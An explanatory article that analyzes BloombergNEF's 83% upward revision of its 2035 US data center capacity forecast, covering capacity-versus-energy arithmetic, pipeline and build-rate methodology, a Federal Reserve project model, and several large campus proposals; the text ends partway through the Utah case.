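# Why BloombergNEF raised its US data center forecast by 83% between December 2025 and July 2026

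## What did BloombergNEF forecast, and what exactly rose by 83%?

BloombergNEF (BNEF) is the energy research arm of Bloomberg L.P., the financial data and news company. It forecasts how much electricity and fuel the world will use and which technologies will supply them. Utilities, investors, equipment makers and government agencies subscribe to its research and use it to plan power plants and transmission lines, which take years to build. Subscribers get the full reports, while the public gets short summaries and analysts' comments to the press. Since 2025, BNEF's forecast for data centers in the United States has been among its most widely reported products. A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their cooling and electrical equipment. Some data centers store files and run websites, and a growing share train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

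BNEF has published three versions of this forecast, each looking ahead to 2035. *Power for AI*, by BNEF analysts Kou and Limandibhratha (April 2025), put US data centers at almost 35 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 and forecast 78 GW in 2035. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. On 1 December 2025, BNEF raised the 2035 figure by 36%, to 106 GW. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* attributed the increase to a wave of new projects. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) described the increase as notable, partly because BNEF tends to forecast less data center growth than the federal government and other analysts do. On 21 July 2026, BNEF raised the 2035 figure by 83%, from 106 GW to 194 GW. The public summary, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), also forecasts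 118 GW in operation by 2030, an upward revision of 52%.

| Forecast published | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 | Change in the 2035 figure | Share of US electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 35 GW (2024) | – | 78 GW | – | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | 40 GW (2025) | about 78 GW | 106 GW | +36% | – |
| July 2026 | 47 GW (end of 2025) | 118 GW | 194 GW | +83% | about 20% |

The December figure for 2030, about 78 GW, is calculated by dividing 118 GW by 1.52. The starting points differ partly because BNEF had undercounted. *Data center power demand to triple by 2035* (Gülen, 2025) gave the December starting point as 40 GW, but the trade news site Utility Dive reported that capacity at the end of 2025 was more than 47 GW, 16% above BNEF's own forecast.

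The 83% is the increase from BNEF's December forecast for 2035 to its July forecast for the same year. It is not the industry's growth rate. On the July figures, the industry would roughly quadruple between the end of 2025 and 2035. BNEF also changed its view of when growth would happen. In December, it expected growth to slow from 7 or 8 GW a year before 2030 to less than 6 GW a year between 2030 and 2035, or about 28 GW over those five years. In July, it expected 76 GW of growth over the same five years, about 15 GW a year, with no slowdown. More than half of the extra 88 GW is therefore growth after 2030, in the years for which the fewest projects have broken ground.

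### Capacity, average load and energy

The gigawatts in the table are **installed capacity**, the most power that operating data centers can draw at once. **Average load** is the power they draw on average over a year. It is lower because servers are not always busy, operators keep spare equipment, and a new hall takes time to fill. Average load divided by installed capacity is the **utilization rate**. A data center with 100 megawatts of capacity and a utilization rate of 60% has an average load of 60 megawatts. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses about 526,000 megawatt-hours, or roughly half a terawatt-hour (TWh). Grid planners need the capacity figure to work out how large a connection a site needs and how much generation must stand ready for it. They need average load to work out how much fuel power plants will burn and how much electricity utilities will sell.

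In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha forecast 78 GW of capacity in 2035 and, separately, average hourly consumption of 49 gigawatt-hours, up from 16 in 2024. One gigawatt-hour used every hour is one gigawatt of average load, so their forecast implied that utilization would rise from about 46% to about 63%.

Most later coverage did not distinguish capacity from consumption, partly because of BNEF's own wording. Its April and December summaries both call the capacity figure "power demand", as does Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). The headline of Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) has "power use" rising by 36%. After the July forecast, the energy news site Latitude Media correctly wrote "power capacity", but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) has "usage" reaching 194 GW, and Itdaily's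 *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* reported that expected electricity demand had risen by 83%. Engineers use "demand" for the peak power a customer may need, so the word is defensible, but most readers will take it to mean consumption.

BNEF raised its forecast of installed US data center capacity in 2035 by 83%. In its July summary, BNEF describes the 118 GW as "installed US data center capacity" and the 194 GW as data centers that will be online. It also divides the 2035 total by type of developer and labels the parts as capacity.

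Expected energy use may not have risen by the same percentage as capacity. BNEF's December forecast had utilization rising from 59% to 69%, according to TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035*. At 69%, 106 GW of capacity means an average load of 73 GW. That is 49% more than the average load of 49 GW in the April forecast, although capacity rose by only 36% between the two forecasts. The public summary of the July forecast gives no utilization rate, so the change in expected energy use since December can only be estimated.

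### How 194 GW becomes a fifth of US electricity

If December's 69% still holds, 194 GW of data centers would have an average load of about 134 GW and use about 1,170 TWh a year. This estimate can be checked against BNEF's forecast, reported by Latitude Media, that data centers will account for about 20% of US electricity consumption in 2035, up from 5.9% now.

The check requires an estimate of US electricity demand outside data centers, which can be derived from the April 2025 forecast. That forecast's average data center load of 49 GW comes to 429 TWh a year, which Kou and Limandibhratha equated with 8.6% of US demand. This implies total demand of about 5,000 TWh in 2035, with about 4,560 TWh going to all other uses. If data centers instead use 1,170 TWh and other demand stays the same, their share of the new total is 20.4%, very close to BNEF's figure.

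The same method works for the other years for which BNEF has given a share, with the remainder rising in a straight line from about 3,860 TWh in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported the 2030 share.

| Year | Installed capacity | Assumed utilization | Average load | Energy in a year | Calculated share | BNEF's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47 GW | 59% | 28 GW | 243 TWh | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| 2030 | 118 GW | 59% | 70 GW | 610 TWh | 12.6% | about 12% |
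| 2035 | 194 GW | 69% | 134 GW | 1,170 TWh | 20.4% | about 20% |

These calculations are illustrations, not BNEF's own workings, but they show that 194 GW cannot be an average load. If it were, data centers would use 1,700 TWh a year and their share would be about 27%. The calculations give a much less exact figure for utilization. A share of exactly 20% implies a rate of about 67% if BNEF has not changed its estimate of the remaining demand since April 2025, and a lower estimate of that demand would imply a lower rate.

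The 2030 row fits only if utilization has hardly risen by then. Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* gives an earlier BNEF estimate that US data centers will consume around 400 TWh in 2030, which also implies 59% utilization on December's roughly 78 GW of capacity. One likely reason is that when capacity grows this fast, much of it in any year is new and only partly full.

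By the same arithmetic, the 106 GW that BloombergNEF forecast in December would have used about 12% of US electricity in 2035. The revision raised the expected share by about two-thirds, to roughly a fifth. The share rose by less than 83% because the additional data centers also increase total US electricity use.

BNEF's worldwide figures allow a looser comparison. The press release for its New Energy Outlook 2025 forecast that data centers would account for 4.5% of global power demand in 2035. By November 2026, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, had put that figure at 7%, or 2,354 TWh. The illustrative 1,170 TWh for the United States would be about half of that. In the April 2025 forecasts, the US share was a little over a third, or 429 of 1,200 TWh. A larger US share is plausible, since BNEF expects the country to host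 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by the power they need.

The public summaries do not state whether BNEF's headline gigawatts include cooling and the other systems around the computing equipment. Some of the charts that accompanied the April and December forecasts count "IT load" or "IT power capacity", which covers only the computing equipment. The calculated shares match BNEF's without any extra allowance for cooling, which suggests that the headline figures cover whole sites. But a lower utilization rate combined with such an allowance would produce the same totals.

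The share also varies widely by region. BNEF expects data centers to use 34% of the electricity in PJM and 22% in ERCOT in 2035, Itdaily reported. PJM runs the grid for 13 states from the Mid-Atlantic to Illinois, including northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centers, and ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. Together they already had more than half of the country's data center capacity at the end of 2025, with about 16 GW in PJM and 8.9 GW in ERCOT, according to estimates in Utility Dive. Like the national figure of 20%, the regional percentages are shares of energy, not of peak demand.

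### Projects and developers

Most of the 194 GW does not exist yet. BNEF divides data center development into two phases. In preconstruction, the developer looks for a site and secures land, a power supply and permits. In construction, it builds and equips the halls. In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha put the typical length of these phases at 4.8 and 2.4 years. At that pace, a project started in July 2026 would open in late 2033.

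An **early-stage project** is one that a developer has announced but has not committed to or started building. A **committed project**, as the industry usually uses the term, is one for which the developer has secured the essentials but has not broken ground. The **pipeline** consists of early-stage projects, committed projects and projects under construction. It excludes data centers already in operation, which make up installed capacity.

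The 83% increase applies only to BNEF's **base case**, now 194 GW. Developers delay or drop many projects in the pipeline, so BNEF bases this forecast on the ones it considers likely to materialize. The biggest reason BNEF gives for raising it is that the pipeline has grown by 101 GW since December. In July the firm also published a higher projection, the **AI-chip scenario**, based on expected sales of AI chips.

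In July, BNEF also split developers into two groups for the first time. The first is **hyperscalers**, companies that run computing services on a very large scale. BNEF uses the word for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services. The second group is all other developers, including colocation companies, which rent out space and power to tenants; former cryptocurrency miners that have converted their sites; and firms that have never built a data center before. BNEF expects hyperscaler capacity to triple to 57 GW in 2035, and the second group's capacity to grow almost fivefold to 138 GW. (The two add up to 195 GW because of rounding.) Much of the second group's growth comes from **gigawatt campuses**, single sites planned for 1 GW or more.

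On these numbers, the four hyperscalers would have 29% of US capacity in 2035. In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha had them controlling 42%. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because hyperscalers rent a good deal of space in buildings that other companies develop, and the public summaries don't show how BNEF assigned leased capacity for each figure. Hyperscalers could therefore develop a smaller share of capacity and still use as large a share of the country's computing power as before.

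## How does BloombergNEF turn a list of projects into a forecast?

BloombergNEF models its base case for power demand from the known projects in the pipeline and the pace at which developers build. It tracks projects in a database of the world's data centers, which records each site's capacity, owner and status. The forecast also requires estimates of how long a project takes to open and how much of the planned capacity developers will finish. BloombergNEF has publicly described each of these inputs, but not in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the forecast.

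A simplified version of the calculation for any future year is:

*capacity in that year = capacity open today + (planned capacity × expected build rate), added up over all projects due to open by then*

### The database and its stages

BloombergNEF's *2026 Sustainable Energy in America Factbook* uses the firm's own data and data from DC Byte, a company that tracks data centers. The factbook sorts capacity into four stages: early stage, committed, under construction and live. Committed projects have confirmed land, power and permits. At the end of March 2025, the United States had 23 GW live and another 48 GW committed or under construction.

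Those figures count only IT capacity. A second chart in the Factbook covers whole facilities and shows 34 GW for 2024 and 41 GW for 2025. These totals are close to the starting points of the April and December forecasts, which is further evidence that BNEF's headline figures also cover whole facilities.

The size of the early stage is harder to establish. The Factbook's text gives a total of 236 GW including early-stage announcements, which would make about 70% of the total early-stage. But the accompanying chart's axis stops at 90 GW, which leaves room for less than 20 GW of early-stage projects. BNEF analysts said at a briefing covered in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (2026) that most of the new project capacity was at an early stage by July 2026, with few details available.

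A database like this can miss projects or add them late. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, BNEF analyst Arnold (2026) counted 15.9 GW of US IT capacity under construction at the end of September 2025. Worldwide, 16% less capacity entered construction that quarter than in the previous one. Arnold thought new starts were probably being reported late, since people in the industry described no slowdown. Utility Dive reported that BNEF's undercount of capacity at the end of 2025 was largest in Texas, where BNEF had expected 7.4 GW and later estimated 8.9 GW.

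A tracker can also overcount by including the same project twice. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" one project in neighboring jurisdictions. If two versions become public, a tracker will count both unless someone recognizes them as the same project. BNEF does not explain in its public summaries how it removes duplicates.

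### How much of the pipeline counts

BNEF uses historic build rates, the share of past projects that developers completed, to decide how much of the pipeline to count. Mark Daly, BNEF's head of technology and innovation and a co-author of the July report, told Latitude Media that these rates could be "too generous". Developers now face more competition than ever for labor and electrical equipment, long waits for grid connections, and opposition from voters of both parties.

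One way to apply such rates is to give each stage its own weight, with close to 100% for a site under construction and much less for an early-stage project. In its public summaries, BNEF gives no weights and doesn't say which years the historic rates come from or whether they differ by type of developer. For every 100 GW of early-stage projects, a weight of 50% instead of 30% adds 20 GW to the forecast, more than the capacity of all the data centers now operating in PJM.

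Past completion rates may be too high for today's early-stage projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a "structural oversupply" of these projects. If so, developers will complete a smaller share than they did when announcements were scarcer.

A pipeline can also shrink quickly when its projects have to commit money. Ohio Power Co.'s pipeline of demand fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a tariff that requires financial commitments from large new customers, according to BloombergNEF. Those figures are for large-load requests, which are applications to a utility for a connection big enough to need its own study. BloombergNEF may never have counted many of these requests as projects.

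Developers have formally canceled few projects so far. BNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha put the number at 20 in 2026 up to the July briefing, with far more still moving forward, Inside Climate News reported. But cancellations are a poor measure of how many projects fail, because a developer can let a project lapse without announcing it. BNEF's estimates can also be too low, as its December estimate for the end of 2025 was, even though that date was only weeks away.

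### Are development times getting shorter?

A project's development time determines the year it enters the forecast. In 2025, BloombergNEF used a single average of about seven years. In July 2026, it gave separate figures for two types of developer. Hyperscalers take 5.3 years, including 3 before construction, and all others take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. That leaves 2.3 and 2.7 years for construction, so nearly all of the difference arises before construction starts.

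BNEF also wrote in July that development times are shortening and that this affects its forecast, but it gave no new overall average to compare with the old one. An average calculated from the July figures depends on how much weight hyperscalers get. The table shows the average for two weights: their share of US capacity in April 2025, from Kou and Limandibhratha, and the share BNEF expects them to have in 2035.

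| Average | Before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF's own, April 2025 | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |
| July 2026 figures, 42% hyperscalers | 4.6 years | 2.5 years | 7.1 years |
| July 2026 figures, 29% hyperscalers | 4.9 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |

On these figures, the overall average has hardly changed. It would be below 7.2 years only if hyperscalers made up more than about 39% of the total, and BNEF reports that most of the capacity it has added to the pipeline belongs to other developers. The comparison is rough because BNEF may average over projects rather than gigawatts.

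An earlier BNEF finding also suggests that development times have changed little. In early 2026, Helen Kou, its head of US power research, told Latitude Media that BNEF's data showed no change in the time projects took to move from early stage to committed, from committed to construction, or from construction to operation. BNEF had expected the AI boom to shorten development significantly. Developers blamed local obstacles such as permits and grid connections.

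Both statements could be true. Each group of developers may have become faster while the slower group's share of projects grew, or BNEF may have gathered new data in the months between the statements. Testing these explanations would require earlier figures for each group, which the public summaries do not include.

BNEF may also underestimate how long projects take. If it measures development times on completed projects, a project begun in 2023 counts toward the 2026 average only if it was built quickly. Because many projects started recently, leaving out the slower ones makes the average too short.

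Other firms give much shorter timelines. S&P Global says permits typically take one to two years and construction 12 to 14 months, or two to three years in all. Much of the difference is probably because BNEF also counts the time spent finding a site and securing land and a power supply, which can take years before a developer applies for a permit.

### Why a project announced in 2026 hardly affects 2028

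Suppose a developer starts work on a 1 GW campus in July 2026 and announces it immediately, and BNEF adds it to the database as an early-stage project. At the average pace in the 2025 reports, construction would begin in spring 2031 and the campus would open in autumn 2033. Based on the July 2026 figures, it would open in late 2031 if the developer were a hyperscaler and in late 2034 otherwise.

In all of these cases, the campus adds nothing to the forecast for 2028 or 2030. The amount it adds to the forecast for 2035 depends on the build rate. At a rate of 40%, for example, it would add 0.4 GW.

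The total for 2028 depends on projects that are much further along. With a construction time of 2.4 years, a data center must break ground by about August 2026 to open by the end of 2028. New announcements come too late to change the 2028 total much, but delays at existing construction sites could. BNEF made the same point in its December report, which Gülen quotes: "developments in earlier stages affect the tail end of our forecast the most."

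The July revision does not fully fit this pattern. BNEF attributed the rise in its 2030 figure mainly to the growth of the pipeline, yet even a hyperscaler that started a project in 2026 would not normally open it before 2031. Many of the projects added to the database had probably been in development for some time. A developer may spend years securing land and power before announcing a project, so it can enter the list when it is nearly ready to build. BNEF also raised its count of capacity at the end of 2025, which lifts the forecast for every later year.

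### A published model of the same type

A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar method in full. It forecasts spending on US data centers, including the computers inside them, so its results are in dollars rather than gigawatts. Its list of projects comes from Dodge Construction Network, a data company whose records the Census Bureau also uses to measure construction.

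Their model needs three numbers besides the list: the **abandonment rate**, which is the share of planned projects that never start construction; the time from plan to start; and the time from start to completion. Total spending *I* in month *t* is then:

*I*(*t*) = Σ *V*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ, added up over all projects *i* for which *s*ᵢ ≤ *t* < *s*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ

*V*ᵢ is the cost of project *i*, *s*ᵢ is the month construction starts, and *T*ᵢ is the number of months it takes. The condition on the right selects the projects under construction in month *t*. The formula spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction period. A $1 billion data center typically takes about 19 months to build, so it contributes about $53 million in each of those months. In a capacity forecast like BNEF's, by contrast, a project's gigawatts are added to the total when it opens and stay there.

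The Dodge records run from 2003 to September 2025 and cover 3,916 data center projects after cleaning. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated the abandonment rate from the 1,711 projects whose outcome they could determine. They estimated the two time spans from the projects that started or finished construction.

| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 1,711 | 169 |
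| Abandonment rate | 33% | 30% |
| Average time from plan to start | 11 months | 15 months |
| Average time from start to completion | 9 months | 20 months |

The abandonment rate ranged from about 20% to 45%, depending on the year. Earlier research found a rate of 46% for commercial construction overall, so planned data centers have been somewhat more likely to go ahead than offices or shops.

The 33% doesn't apply directly to BNEF's pipeline, because BNEF's early-stage projects may be less advanced than Dodge's plans and more likely to fail. Brandsaas and colleagues treat a project as abandoned if it has been in planning for four years without starting, because about 95% of the projects that go ahead start within that time. BNEF's average time before construction is 4.8 years. If both periods were measured from the same point, the typical BNEF project would count as abandoned before it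 broke ground. Dodge evidently starts tracking projects later, when more of the preparation is complete.

The historical projects were also much smaller than today's. Those in the sample cost $100 million on average, and half cost about $10 million or less, while the plans that entered the Dodge records in the first nine months of 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. Brandsaas and colleagues found that large projects were abandoned about as often as the rest, but few past projects were anywhere near as large as the biggest now planned. BNEF's historic build rates must have the same weakness, since its pipeline now contains more than 70 projects of a gigawatt or more.

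#### A thousand simulations

Brandsaas and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times to show the uncertainty. In each run, they drew the three numbers at random from a narrow range around their averages, then randomly chose which planned projects would survive. On average, spending rose from an annual rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The middle 90% of runs ranged from about $240 billion to $450 billion in that quarter. For the period with official data, the simulated totals were close to the investment the team estimated from the national accounts.

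Most of the spread came from a handful of very large projects, such as Stargate, OpenAI's program of AI data centers. The results had two peaks, one for runs in which these projects went ahead and a lower one for runs in which they did not. BNEF's pipeline could have the same problem, because some of its projects are as large as 10 GW. At a build rate of 67%, a 10 GW campus adds 6.7 GW to a forecast, but it may end up adding nothing or the full 10 GW. With so much capacity in so few projects, the forecast total can be far off even if the average build rate is right.

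The average result is also sensitive to the abandonment rate. If that rate rose from 33% to 45%, the share of projects that survive would fall from 67% to 55%, and average spending would fall by 18%. BNEF forecasts that US capacity will grow by 147 GW between the end of 2025 and 2035, so reducing that growth by 18% would lower the 2035 figure by about 26 GW. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, since projects already under construction rarely fail.

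#### Plans that do not exist yet

These results all concern the near term, when spending comes from plans already in the records. To project further ahead, Brandsaas and colleagues had to assume how many new plans would arrive. They tried three rates, each set relative to the average from the start of 2024 to September 2025.

| Inflow of new plans | Annual rate of spending, end of 2026 | End of 2027 |
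|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the recent pace | $413 billion | $357 billion |
| The recent pace | $464 billion | $612 billion |
| Twice the recent pace | $526 billion | $921 billion |

At the end of 2026, the highest of the three cases is 27% above the lowest. A year later, it is about 2.6 times the lowest, and the paper's summary gives the rounded range as $360 billion to $930 billion. All three cases use the same existing plans, worth more than $1 trillion, so beyond a year or two the forecast depends mainly on plans that nobody has announced. Brandsaas and colleagues expect that dependence to grow after 2027.

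### Does BNEF allow for future announcements?

BNEF uses longer development times than S&P Global, so its list of existing projects remains useful for longer. At the 2025 average development time, projects begun after July 2026 would affect only the last two years or so of the forecast. The cutoff varies by type of developer. A hyperscaler could begin a project as late as September 2030 and still open it by the end of 2035, while other developers would have to begin by about August 2027. If S&P Global's shorter timelines are more accurate, projects not yet begun in July 2026 could open as early as mid-2028.

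The public summaries do not state whether BNEF adds an allowance for projects that have not yet been announced, and the evidence from its forecasts is mixed. In the December forecast, growth slowed after 2030, as it would if BNEF counted only known projects and the list began to run out. The July forecast showed no slowdown, which could be due to the larger pipeline or to a new assumption about future announcements.

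In 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha wrote that the realities of project development limit BNEF's near-term forecasts, while its long-term outlook is based on the "fundamentals" of how much data people will use and how much energy it takes to process, store and move it. Such an outlook would implicitly include unannounced projects. But the passage follows a global forecast to 2050, and it does not give the year BNEF switches from one approach to the other.

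BloombergNEF's July summary describes the AI-chip scenario as an upper bound on how much the pipeline could grow. This suggests that the base case takes the current pipeline roughly as it stands, probably with little or no allowance for future announcements.

The meaning of the 83% increase depends on whether BNEF counts only known projects. If it does, its forecast will rise whenever developers announce more projects than they drop, even if everyone expected them to keep announcing. Part of the July increase would then reflect seven more months of expected announcements rather than a surprise about the industry. If BNEF had already allowed for new projects in December, an increase of 88 GW would mean that announcements had far exceeded its expectations.

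An allowance for projects not yet announced would be hard to set, because the pace of announcements is unsteady. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) recorded 36 GW of newly disclosed capacity in the first quarter of 2026, 19% less than in the previous quarter, as developers turned from new sites to the projects they already had. Assuming one quarter's pace for the next several years would give a very different total for 2035 than assuming the other's. Leaving future projects out avoids that guess but makes the forecast too low. Build rates that are "too generous" make it too high, and nothing in the method ensures that the two errors cancel out.

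## What entered the pipeline between December 2025 and July 2026?

BloombergNEF attributes its July revision mainly to the 101 GW of growth in the announced pipeline. That is more than twice the capacity of all US data centers operating at the end of 2025. It is also more than four times the IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, which Arnold put at just over 23 GW.

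BNEF analyst Limandibhratha said the firm had added about 100 GW of project capacity "in the last year", Utility Dive reported. This conflicts with the net growth of 101 GW since December, which requires more than 101 GW of additions in that period because a pipeline loses capacity whenever a data center opens or a developer drops a project. Limandibhratha was probably restating the written figure loosely. Growth of 101 GW in seven and a half months is about 13 GW a month, while 100 GW in a year is about 8 GW a month.

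BNEF's July summary does not give the pipeline's total size or break down the 101 GW by stage. The best public substitute is the tracker run by Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm.

### How large is the pipeline?

Wood Mackenzie's disclosed pipeline more than tripled in 15 months. In the table, the 2024 figure comes from the American Public Power Association (2026), the 2025 figures from Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*, and the 2026 figures from a later American Public Power Association summary. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

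| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed pipeline | 93 GW | 241 GW | 331 GW |
| Share under active development | – | 33% | about 40% |
| Under active development | – | 80 GW | 132 GW |
| The rest | – | 161 GW | 199 GW |

The pipeline grew by 90 GW in the first quarter of 2026, so BNEF's figure of 101 GW over a longer period looks plausible. The part under active development grew by about 52 GW, some of which came from projects already in the pipeline.

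Wood Mackenzie counted only 36 GW of the 90 GW as newly disclosed in the quarter. Much of the other 54 GW seems to come from corrections to earlier quarters. Wood Mackenzie first put additions in the last quarter of 2025 at 25 GW, but its later figures imply about 44 GW. Its estimate for the third quarter rose from about 50 GW to more than 60 GW. These two corrections explain roughly 30 GW, and the rest may be older projects that developers enlarged.

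BNEF's 101 GW could include the same kind of late entry. According to Wood Mackenzie, new disclosures peaked in the third quarter of 2025, before BNEF published its December forecast, and fell in each of the next two quarters. The July revision may therefore partly reflect projects that were announced in 2025 but that BNEF had not recorded by December.

The largest projects tend to be the least advanced. In Wood Mackenzie's data, 53% of projects have passed permitting, but they account for only 32% of the capacity. The average project that has not passed permitting is about 2.4 times as large as the average one that has. Projects entering construction in 2026 are also less energy-dense than those at earlier stages.

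Utilities' own lists of large customers also mix likely projects with speculative ones. Wood Mackenzie found that capacity in advanced discussions with utilities rose from 37 GW to 107 GW in one quarter, which suggests that many early projects were moving toward signed agreements. Uncommitted capacity also rose substantially, mostly at utilities in ERCOT, where 86% of the commitments are speculative or in early study. In PJM, Wood Mackenzie has high confidence in more than a third of the commitments.

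Plans for gas plants grew at a similar rate. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of gas-fired capacity planned on site at US data centers by the middle of 2026, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). That was roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, so developers proposed about 95 GW in six months. This only loosely supports BNEF's 101 GW, because a developer can add a gas plant to a data center that was already in the pipeline, and a site that runs on its own power needs spare generators. Trackers also disagree about the total, which BNEF put at 124 GW in July. Jenny Martos, who wrote the Global Energy Monitor report, told Axios that it was "nearly impossible" to tell fanciful proposals from realistic ones.

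### More projects, or bigger ones?

In December 2025, BloombergNEF had already noted that growth was coming from larger data centers as well as more of them. It had added nearly 150 projects to its tracker over the previous year and reported that nearly a quarter of them exceeded 500 MW, more than double the previous year's share. TechCrunch reported that only 10% of existing data centers drew more than 50 MW at the time.

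By July, more than 70 projects had reached a gigawatt. Limandibhratha said BNEF had considered a 1 GW project large a year earlier, and that the multi-gigawatt sites were "really skewing the project pipeline".

Data center projects vary so much in size that counting them reveals little about total capacity. In southern Ohio, the energy developer SB Energy plans a campus of about 10 GW near the village of Piketon. About 25 miles away, SOAR AI has leased one industrial building and reserved up to 400 MW of additional power, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Each counts as one project in a tracker, but the Piketon campus would have about 25 times the capacity.

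A few such sites can make up most of a national total. Suppose a tracker adds 150 projects in each of two years. Every project in the first year is 200 MW, but ten in the second year are much larger.

| Project size | Projects added in year 1 | Projects added in year 2 | Capacity in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 150 | 140 | 28 GW |
| 2 GW | 0 | 8 | 16 GW |
| 10 GW | 0 | 2 | 20 GW |
| Total | 150 (30 GW) | 150 | 64 GW |

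The number of projects was the same in both years and the typical project was still 200 MW, but the capacity added more than doubled in the second year. Ten sites, or 7% of the projects, supply 56% of that year's capacity. If developers cancelled the two largest sites, the year's total would fall by 31%.

BNEF has not published the number of projects behind its 101 GW, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from more projects and how much from larger ones. Its figures do show that the pipeline is concentrated in the largest projects. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest, totaling 87 GW, or about 1.7 GW each. If the other 48 are similar in size, the 100 largest projects total about 167 GW. Even if those 48 are much smaller, the total is at least 105 GW, because more than 70 projects reach a gigawatt.

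Spending is also concentrated in a small share of projects. GlobalData, a market research firm, counted 681 US data center projects above $25 million in early April 2026, with a total planned cost of $1.5 trillion, according to World Construction Network. That is an average of $2.2 billion per project. In Wood Mackenzie's data, 6% of projects account for 42% of disclosed spending, so the average project in that group costs about 11 times as much as the average of the rest. Wood Mackenzie describes many of the largest projects as speculative.

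### Four of the campuses

BNEF's public summary does not list the campuses that entered its pipeline. Local reporting and company filings describe two of the largest proposals of 2026, in Ohio and Utah, in some detail. The entries for Texas and Virginia are less certain because they come from AI Buildout Tracker, an anonymous website. A dash means that these sources do not give the detail.

| | Pike County, Ohio | Box Elder County, Utah (Stratos) | Hubbard, Texas | Pittsylvania County, Virginia (Berry Hill) |
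|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | SB Energy | O'Leary Digital | Nexus Data Centers | STACK Infrastructure |
| Full plan | 10 GW | 7.5 GW, possibly 9 GW | up to 7.2 GW | $100 billion over 30 years |
| First phase | 0.8 GW | 1.5 GW | 0.6 GW | – |
| Power | Grid first, then gas | On-site gas | – | – |
| Tenant | OpenAI, about 8 GW | – | – | – |
| Became public | March 2026 | Spring 2026 | – | Approved May 2026 |
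| Latest reported status | Land cleared, no foundations (November) | Pre-development (October) | First phase under construction (mid-2026) | Approved |

The first phases of the Ohio, Utah and Texas campuses total 2.9 GW, while their full plans total about 25 GW, a quarter of BNEF's 101 GW. A tracker that records each campus at its full size therefore adds more than eight times as much capacity as the developers plan to build first. Berry Hill's spending is spread over 30 years, so much of that campus would open after 2035, if at all.

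#### Pike County, Ohio

In March 2026, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced a 10 GW campus on the federally owned site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Its later permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). A tracker could easily record the two locations as separate projects.

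In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW at the campus for 20 years, with construction in stages through 2032. The campus had no announced tenant of that size when BNEF published its July forecast. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, powered mostly by the existing grid. Later stages depend on new supply, and SB Energy has announced plans to invest $33 billion in more than 9 GW of gas-fired generation and more than $4 billion in transmission lines.

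Most of that supply was still only planned in November. Cape Fear Advisors found in the filings that SB Energy described the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed". A 1.77 GW plant at the site had reached the hearing stage with state regulators, a 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage, and a third plant, of about 3.5 GW, appeared only in a filing with PJM. Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations.

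Nvidia, which makes the processors the campus will use, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the tenant's obligations, support that few new developers could expect. But SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to step back from reservations of power equipment. SB Energy also planned to raise money by going public, and by the fall it was considering waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

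SB Energy's schedule is faster than BNEF's average for developers that are not hyperscalers. At the average pace, a project started in March 2026 would open in the summer of 2034, two years after SB Energy plans to finish. But the company may have started work well before its announcement, and it is reusing an old industrial site.

#### Box Elder County, Utah

The Stratos project shows that a campus can shrink soon after it enters a pipeline. O'Leary Digital, a company co-founded by Kevin O'Leary, wants to build it in the Hansel Valley, a large undeveloped area in northern Utah. In May, county commissioners approved two resolutions that allowed the plan to proceed. In June, after a public backlash, the president of Utah's Senate demanded a large reduction and O'Leary agreed to halve the project, according to *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half* (Thurgood, 2026).

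Roth (2026), in *New 'Wonder Valley' data center diagrams reveal 17% power reduction*, reported that new maps from the company showed half the original acreage but only 17% less power. A 17% cut from 9 GW leaves about 7.5 GW, which matches the generating capacity in the developer's October water permit application. That application covers 11 clusters of data center buildings, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*.

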